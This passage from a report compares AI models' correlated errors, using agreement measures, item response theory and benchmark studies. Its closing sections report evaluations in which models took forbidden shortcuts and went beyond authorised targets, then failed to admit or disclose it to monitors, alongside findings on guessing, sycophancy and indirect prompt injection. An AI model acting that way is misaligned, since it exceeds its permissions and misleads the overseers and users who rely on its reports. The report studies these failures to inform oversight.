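In a simulation of how this could affect job applicants, twenty firms each picked a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the real models the share was around 20%, though some of them may have been wrong for the job. When each firm could hire one person, firms did best with the latest models from the various companies. These models overlapped more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

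All these models are now old. The "latest" ones in the simulation included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, and their vendors have since replaced them several times.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Kim and colleagues' rate starts from the questions that both models miss, so it ignores how many such questions there are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes in both parts of error overlap. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

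κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement between two models, and c_exp is the agreement to expect from two unconnected models that are equally accurate. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance, 1 is the maximum, and a negative value means they disagree more often than independent models would.

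Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. They agree on 81 questions, so c_obs is 0.81. Chance agreement, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so κ is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. If two models with 90% accuracy also agreed on 81 questions, c_exp would be 0.813 and κ about −0.02. Both pairs have the same raw agreement, but only the less accurate pair makes the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

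The example treats each answer as a single choice, but a language model assigns a probability to every option, and CAPA uses these probabilities when they are available. A model that splits two options 51 to 49 gives almost the same probabilities as one that splits them 49 to 51, though their top answers differ. To find c_obs, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average the sums over all questions. In c_exp, a model's accuracy becomes the average probability it gives to the correct option.

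Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared every model only with models from other developers. More accurate models tended to have higher κ, both overall and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues judged that the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results support each other less than results from separate datasets would.

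Goel and colleagues found the same grading distortion as Kim and colleagues. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, once the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. A buyer therefore can't get a neutral grader just by excluding the models on trial and other models from the same vendors.

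### Forecasts and research questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro make similar forecasting errors. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. The error on a question is the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, a mean of 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near-certainty. The mean correlation was then 0.78.

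Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If one forecaster answers 30% to every question and another answers 40%, their errors are perfectly correlated, because the same outcomes drive both. Unforeseeable events push the correlation up whether or not the forecasters share a bias.

Two other results are harder to explain by unforeseeable events. First, all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Second, the site's human forecasters did much better on the same questions. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, while Claude's was 0.161 and the other two models' about 0.18. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. However, the humans could follow the news while a question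 was open, and the models saw only its title and background.

Spiro also found signs that people had the bias first. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overestimated technology questions by 25 points, as the models did. Human and model biases correlated at 0.87 across five topics, but that is too few topics to be conclusive.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models than Spiro's study did. Experts wrote or selected 1,125 questions covering 43 kinds of research task in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of these models' scores by task was above 0.8. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning the synthesis of a molecule but 23% on working out a molecule's structure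 from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

Those correlations show that the models do poorly on the same kinds of task, but not that they make the same mistakes. Song and colleagues tested four models on 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, and all four models made the same mistake on 4 of the questions.

The researchers then collected the two questions from each task that leading models most often missed. Nearly every model scored below 12% on these 86 questions, partly because of how the researchers chose them. The exception was GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer and costs about twelve times as much. It correctly answered 9 questions that every other model got wrong. On those 9 questions, a vendor could already fix a failure shared by all the standard products, but at a higher price.

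### Overlap among the models of 2026

Newer models still make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The pairwise error correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unconnected and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions, averaged 0.56. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models each err on 8 questions in 100, they would fail together on about 0.6 by chance. At 7.7 times that rate they fail together on about 5, so roughly three fifths of one model's mistakes are also the other's.

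*FinGREAT* (2026) gives a similar result for the even newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages, and 27 of those passages were the same for both. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only two or three. A buyer who switched from one model to the other would remove 8 errors, add 8 new ones, and keep the other 27.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions on Colombian law to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues found a much lower figure, 60%, but the two may not be comparable. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it will be higher than the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same one. For example, when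 three out of four failing models choose the same option, the first share is 75%, but only three of the six possible pairs match, or 50%.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed the problem of tempting options more directly. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, they estimated chance agreement from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same question. Agreement above that baseline averaged roughly 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This test is too strict for measuring flaws that all models share, because a misconception common to all 38 becomes part of the baseline and isn't counted in the result.

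### How much a change of vendor helps

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were correlated about as strongly between leading models from different vendors (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). In *FinGREAT*, two Qwen models shared 64% of their combined errors, and the Claude and GPT models shared 63%. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups reflected ability more than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

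Changing vendor helped more when the task was to look for errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models review the same work in several sessions and compared the problems they reported. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions with different vendors' models shared 37% to 46%. The same-model range is a useful baseline because even repeat sessions with one model turn up different problems. Part of the drop could come from one model reporting more problems than another.

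Getting the same answer repeatedly from one model is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed GPT-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions, with 50 attempts at each. When at least 80% of the attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small further check, GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

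The mistakes of strong and weak models overlapped least. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models with publicly downloadable weights. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so the low correlation alone does not show whether adding them to a panel of stronger models would improve its decisions.

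Some flaws are common among weaker models but not among the best. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The weaker models' scores had a mean correlation of 0.90. On the five questions that separated the models most, the weaker models deviated by more than 80% and the better ones by less than 30%. A buyer who compared only the weaker models could mistake their shared flaws for flaws that all models have.

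### Questions that every model misses

Two models often fail on the same item, but a large group of models rarely all do. All 44 models failed on only 2 of *FinGREAT*'s 483 passages, and all 15 models tested on Colombian law failed on only 5 of the 305 questions. Some of these shared failures may not be the models' fault. Of the five on law questions, Manrique and colleagues traced one to a document the models had not received, one to ambiguous wording and one to a dispute among legal scholars. On the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a more specific one.

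These low rates are less useful to a buyer than they seem, because the more models a test includes, the more likely it is that at least one gets a question right, if only by luck. On questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would all be wrong only 1.3% of the time. And even when one model is right, a buyer without an answer key can't tell which one.

### What answer keys leave out

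Most of these tests use questions with one right answer because that makes errors easy to count. The Colombian benchmark also had 737 written-answer questions, which are closer to what a lawyer would ask. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on those, while the best model scored 0.905 on the multiple-choice questions. The study measured overlap in errors only on the multiple-choice questions.

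Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. One option in the Colombian test read "thirty percent (10%)". Hossain and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter by reversing up to 10% of the answers in their key. The average error correlation among ten small judge models rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

These tests often run models without the tools included in vendors' products. Manrique and colleagues gave the models no internet access, and almost all of them missed a question about a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for their training data. A product that searches the web might have found the ruling. But if several vendors' products rely on the same search results, a false page could lead them all to make the same new error.

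Few of the questions test how a model behaves. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether an agent will delete a file without asking, hide a failed step or flatter a user who is wrong. In the closest test, Hossain and colleagues had the same three leading models judge 300 pairs of other models' responses from a safety dataset. The judges' accuracy fell to 71%, and their error correlation was 0.60. But a model that can pick out the safer response may still not produce it when it acts for a user.

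## Shared flaws or hard questions: what the overlap in errors means

Two unrelated models can get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which each model gets right 95% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each gets right 45% of the time. Both models average 70%. If all the questions were equally hard, both models would miss the same question 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Instead, this happens about 15% of the time, because most of their mistakes are on the hard half, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.30.

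Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. For critical systems, several teams wrote the same program separately, so that a majority vote could override a bug in any one version. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that such versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to teams that use different development methods, which makes joint failure less likely.

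The same objection applies to much of the evidence on AI models. The 60% rate of matching wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found does not adjust for how hard each question is, and neither does CAPA, the measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Exam designers separate a hard paper from a weak class with item response theory. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

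P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. On a question of difficulty 0, models of ability 1 and −1 have chances of 73% and 27% if a = 1, and 95% and 5% if a = 3.

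A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of right and wrong answers, choosing the values that make those answers most probable. A question that most models miss therefore gets a high b.

To see what the formula leaves unexplained, the analyst subtracts the predicted chance of a right answer from each actual result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two models of ability 1 both miss the question of difficulty −1, each has a residual of −0.88, and the product is 0.77. If both miss the question of difficulty 3, the residuals are −0.12 and the product is 0.01. A joint failure on the easy question counts more than 50 times as much. Averaging these products over all the questions and rescaling the average to lie between −1 and 1 gives the residual correlation. It is about zero when the models' failures are connected only by the difficulty of the questions. In the opening example, the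 correlation of 0.30 would disappear if enough models took the test to show which half was hard.

### What is left after the adjustment

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this kind of adjustment to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the adjustment could also account for tempting wrong options. Without a term for difficulty, the models' errors looked at least as correlated as in the earlier studies. Adding that term shrank the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

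Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found the same on a larger collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concluded that shared difficulty could account for most of the joint failure, and that high raw agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden monoculture. However, only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and the published data are too condensed for others to recompute the result.

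To avoid those gaps, Zinner put 1,500 new questions to a fixed panel of ten models. After adjustment for estimated difficulty, a small dependence remained between models from different families (0.068, with an interval of 0.039 to 0.093).

Zinner also grouped models by the questions they failed and checked whether the groups matched vendors. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance, was 0.012 for 127 older models from six families and −0.071 for the new panel. Zinner does not conclude that the vendor is irrelevant, but a buyer cannot treat each vendor as an independent opinion.

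Jo and colleagues did find groups that followed the models' origins on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. The split followed who had contributed the models and which family they belonged to, and was not explained by specialisation in areas such as mathematics or reading, so they concluded that some real monoculture was present. The two findings may differ because most of the models on Hugging Face have downloadable weights, and many contributors adapt the same few base models.

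### When every model receives the same bad input

Models can also fail together because they all receive the same faulty material. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight deployed models to find and repair errors planted in 1,677 tasks. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool.

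The average failure rate hardly moved, from 59.2% with separate versions to 59.9% with a common one, but the number of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 77 to 117. A buyer who looked only at average scores would have seen almost no difference, though a panel of all eight would have let 40 more errors through.

This evidence is tentative. The share of tasks on which at least half the models failed fell slightly, and the study did not meet its own standard for a confirmed result because its analysis departed from the planned weighting and left out a required check. Zinner's earlier study found that severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, multiplying joint failure by 4.3, but it did not measure how often such conflicts arise in practice.

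### Eight models that resemble each other and two that do not

*Response drift across frontier large language models* shows a pattern that question difficulty explains less well. Forty-seven people each rated ten models' responses to 62 open-ended questions by how closely they matched an expert's reference answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, deviated from the references by 78% to 81% on average. Across the questions, the scores of any two of these eight had a correlation of at least 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash deviated by 47% and 49%. Their scores were nearly uncorrelated with each other (r = 0.12) and weakly correlated with those of the other eight.

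When the researchers controlled for each question's average score, the mean correlation among the eight fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. If that is right, a buyer can avoid the eight's common weaknesses by choosing Claude or Gemini, and might gain more by using both, though the researchers did not test a combination. Gemini did better on reasoning (a deviation of 26% against Claude's 40%), and Claude did much better on professional knowledge (46% against Gemini's 83%).

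The result is open to doubt. A correct response that differs from the one reference answer in content or emphasis can score badly, so the eight may resemble each other in how they write more than in what they get wrong. The researchers reply that the gap between the two groups ranged from 0 to 73 points across questions whose references were all in the same style. The control for difficulty came from the same ten models, eight of which form the cluster, so it should have absorbed most of what those eight have in common, yet it removed surprisingly little. The independence of Claude and Gemini may also be particular to these 62 questions, because in Spiro's forecasting study the errors of older Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.74.

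### How the adjustment can hide a shared flaw

Suppose ten vendors' models have all learned from the web the false claim that a certain medicine is safe in pregnancy, and a test has five questions about it. All ten models miss all five. The program that estimates difficulty uses only the models' answers, so it rates the questions as extremely hard and predicts almost no chance of success. Every residual is then about zero, and the adjustment hides a flaw that all ten models share.

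Jo and colleagues write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists." When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which ought to be alike, the residual correlations shrank to noise. The correlations among those same models rose as other vendors' models were added to the analysis. They repeated the test with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and looked correlated only after other types of program were added. In a uniform group, the adjustment rated many questions as very easy or very hard because no model's results differed from the rest.

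Adding vendors to a comparison can expose a fault found only in OpenAI's models, but not one that every vendor's models share, because no model without the fault is available for comparison.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any overlap in errors. With three models, there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. An analyst could define eight types of question, one for each pattern, such as "A and B fail, C succeeds". Results would never vary within a type, so the models would look independent. On both leaderboards, the residual correlations approached zero as the researchers added more dimensions of ability. They advise analysts to decide on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement the baseline should account for, and to check whether the result changes under other reasonable baselines.

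### Difficulty measured on people

An analyst can avoid this circularity by using people's results to measure how hard each question is. If 90% of pharmacists answer the five pregnancy questions correctly, the questions are easy, and ten models all failing them suggests a shared flaw.

The choice matters because difficulty for models and difficulty for students differ a great deal. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of exam questions from 21 models' answers, using a simpler formula without the discrimination term, and compared it with the difficulty measured on students.

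| Exam | Correlation between the two difficulties | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The last column supports the view that models make the same mistakes because the questions are hard. Its values are close to zero, and they would be large if the shared mistakes were on questions that people find easy. Models and students differ in which questions they find hard mainly because models solve some that students get wrong. But these are standard exams on academic subjects, the kind of material that vendors use to test their models before release.

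Tests further from that material give a different result. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used 85 picture puzzles of 17 kinds, such as tracing a rope through a tangle. Three people solved 96.1% on average, while the best of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google solved 10.6%. On five of the 17 kinds, all six models failed every puzzle, while people averaged 4.9 out of 5. An adjustment based on the models' own answers would rate those 25 puzzles as close to impossible and so show no shared flaw in them.

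How a buyer uses the models makes some difference. When Zhang and colleagues let three of them write and run their own image-analysis code, the best solved 50.6% of the puzzles, but all three still failed every puzzle that required counting tangled loops.

Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, found a milder version in quiz questions. In a small pilot comparison, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On the models' weak topics, their scores were about equally low at every level. All 30 models in the study correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only 4 correctly identified what is on the pin a merchant gives Katniss in *The Hunger Games*.

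Researchers need to measure how hard questions are for people, because their own sense of what is easy may be wrong. In *BrainBench* (2026), eight Claude and GPT models all failed the same three of 100 questions in every run. The questions were meant to be trivial for people, but the benchmark had no formal human baseline, so the failures could reflect shared blind spots or badly written questions.

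Comparing models with people also has limits. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well models mark pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well models did on it. Models often struggled with children's spelling and with the way software splits text into fragments. Comparing models with people therefore picks up everything that models do worse, whether the cause is shared training data or the way they process words and images, and it misses the misconceptions that models share with people.

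### Errors that lean the same way

Questions with numerical answers can help distinguish shared flaws from hard questions without any estimate of difficulty. If a question is merely hard, guesses should scatter on both sides of the truth. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the changeover at around two million.

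That tendency explained only part of the overlap. After the researchers removed it, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the models' common error by only about 5%, so faults in the answer key were not the main cause either.

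The models were therefore not guessing at random, but Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know why the models erred in the same direction. The models may have learned the same wrong facts from similar text, or the wording of some questions may mislead any reader. The study had no human answers that could distinguish between these explanations.

### What each side can conclude

A high raw overlap in errors does not prove that models share a defect, because hard questions could also cause it. Zinner's near-zero median gives little sign of special links between pairs of models beyond a common pattern of easy and hard questions. But it doesn't rule out a flaw common to all the models, because the adjustment removes such a flaw before measuring those links.

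Anyone who blames overlapping errors on shared flaws needs evidence from outside the models that the questions are not too hard. The picture puzzles provide that evidence, because people solve them in about half a minute each.

Why the models' errors overlap hardly matters to a buyer deciding whether to pay for a second model. In the opening example, the two models have a residual correlation of zero, yet they are both wrong on the same 15% of the questions, and a buyer who had budgeted for 9% would have too few human checkers. The raw overlap on the buyer's own tasks is the figure to plan with. The cause does matter to a buyer who wants a vendor to fix the fault, because a better product might be able to do a task that people find easy.

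## Behaviour tests: misconduct and weaknesses found in several vendors' models

Zuckerberg's argument that buyers will reject misaligned products concerns conduct, meaning whether an agent keeps to the limits its user sets and is honest about its own work. Most tests of conduct record only how often each model misbehaves. Buyers can use them to compare vendors' rates, but the results seldom show whether different models misbehave on the same tasks.

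### Cheating on cyber-security tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what leading models can do, including whether they can break into computer systems. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment while following rules that limit what it may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines unprompted cheating and defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that serves as a shortcut to the goal.

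A second AI model, the monitor, read the record of every run and flagged attempts to cheat. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because it can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

All five models attempted to cheat in some of their 475 runs. The rates come from The Decoder's news report *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

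| Model | Vendor | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. The pooled rate was 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.4% for Anthropic, so a buyer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would see about a third less cheating. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 2 to 10 percentage points. Neighbouring models are harder to separate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by 2.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

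Even the lowest rate is 1 run in 13. The tests covered only two vendors, so we don't know whether models from Google, Meta or xAI would do much better or worse. The tasks also asked models to hack within limits, and the rate on ordinary office work may be very different.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that the details of a vendor's training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. If so, vendors could reduce it, and part of the difference between them comes from their own choices.

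OpenAI's figures suggest that a vendor can reduce such behaviour quickly. After its models tried to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the commercial product's safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

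GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 12.6% on one test and 48% on another. GPT-6 Astra's 0% and Claude Mythos Preview's 7.8% come from different tasks, so a buyer can't conclude from them that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic. The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of attempts, because a model that never misbehaves in 300 independent attempts could still have a true rate of about 1%.

Cheating can also distort comparisons between vendors. If a model reaches the goal by a forbidden shortcut, an automatic scorer may record a success, making the model look more capable than a rival that followed the rules. For this reason, AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. Cheating significantly affected the results when METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that runs a two-week trial and counts finished tasks may prefer the vendor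 whose model cheats more.

### What the models said about it afterwards

AISI asked the models whether they had taken any suspicious or prohibited action, which is the easiest way to check an agent's conduct. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Answers also varied within the same model. For each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, AISI published one reply that treated the conduct as acceptable and one that treated it as unacceptable.

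Reading a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working, was not a reliable way to detect cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, because the model controls how much it writes before each action. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. Sometimes a model wrote about whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

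These failures matter more to a buyer than the cheating rates do. A firm can tolerate an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten if it can find that run, but it could not rely on these models' own accounts to find it. Switching between the two vendors would not solve this, since AISI found the problem in both vendors' models.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When a model doesn't know a fact, it can admit this or make something up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a test of this behaviour in November 2025. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct:

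guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

A model that answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 50% is wrong on 17 or 18 of the other 35, not on half of all 100.

In the autumn of 2026, the leading vendors' rates differed greatly. The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude Opus 5.5 figure comes from the firm's late-October results, published with its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

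| Model | Vendor | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers, and vendors name their levels differently. "High" was the top level for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so Google's model gets no advantage in the table from a reduced setting. The table gives rates at the settings shown, and a buyer who runs GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower setting to save money may get a different rate.

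A low guessing rate is no use if the model knows little. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If S is the net score and h the guessing rate, both as fractions, the share of right answers is

A = (S + h) / (1 + h).

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's is 48. The formula gives about 59 right and 5 wrong answers in 100 for Carbon, and about 65 right and 17 wrong for Opus. On the remaining questions, each model gives a partial answer or none.

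Which model is better depends on the buyer. Moving from Carbon to Opus adds about 7 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true for a hospital pharmacy, but it may not be for someone collecting ideas to check later.

GPT-6.2 Astra presents the same conflict more sharply, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly.

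The vendors' ranking can change within a year. On the first version of the test, in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the autumn of 2026, Google had the two lowest rates. The two versions use different questions, since Artificial Analysis has removed those that had become too easy, but this can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%. So guessing was a fault in all the main vendors' models, and Google then found a way to reduce it drastically. But Gemini 4 Carbon, the stronger model that Google released about a month after Argon, guesses nearly three times as often as Argon.

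### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by asking them mathematical and medical questions and then disputing their answers. The objections argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right, and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases, with Gemini highest at 62.5% and ChatGPT lowest at 56.7%.

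Those rates overstate the harm because they include the 43.5% of cases in which the model moved to a correct answer, which is often what a user would want. The 14.7% of cases in which it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one are the better measure of the flaw. Vendors have since replaced all three models.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants in the experiments rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. The market argument assumes that buyers dislike the flaw, but if they behave like these participants, a vendor that makes its model less flattering could lose customers.

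### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. If it obeys them, it can leak data or take actions that its user never requested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models this way. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model obeyed some of the planted instructions, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

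On those figures, the better model is 17 times less likely to be fooled on any one attempt, so a buyer gains a great deal by choosing well. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 92% chance in 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a vendor or a buyer's security staff may notice them, but a buyer whose agent reads thousands of messages from strangers should not treat 0.5% as safe.

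Google says the cheating rate of its newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks against it have both fallen to 0%, according to the Chinese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (Huxiu, 2026). Google measured both rates itself, and determined human attackers often succeed where a fixed set of test attacks fails. A buyer would learn more from seeing Carbon in the same competition as its rivals.

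### The same answer for everyone

A model that always gives the same answer to a question with many good answers has a weakness that tests with an answer key don't detect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested 25 models for this weakness, using 100 open-ended queries from real users' conversations and collecting 50 responses per query from each model. To score the similarity of any two responses, they used a program that turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Responses to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models to the same query averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American vendor, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases.

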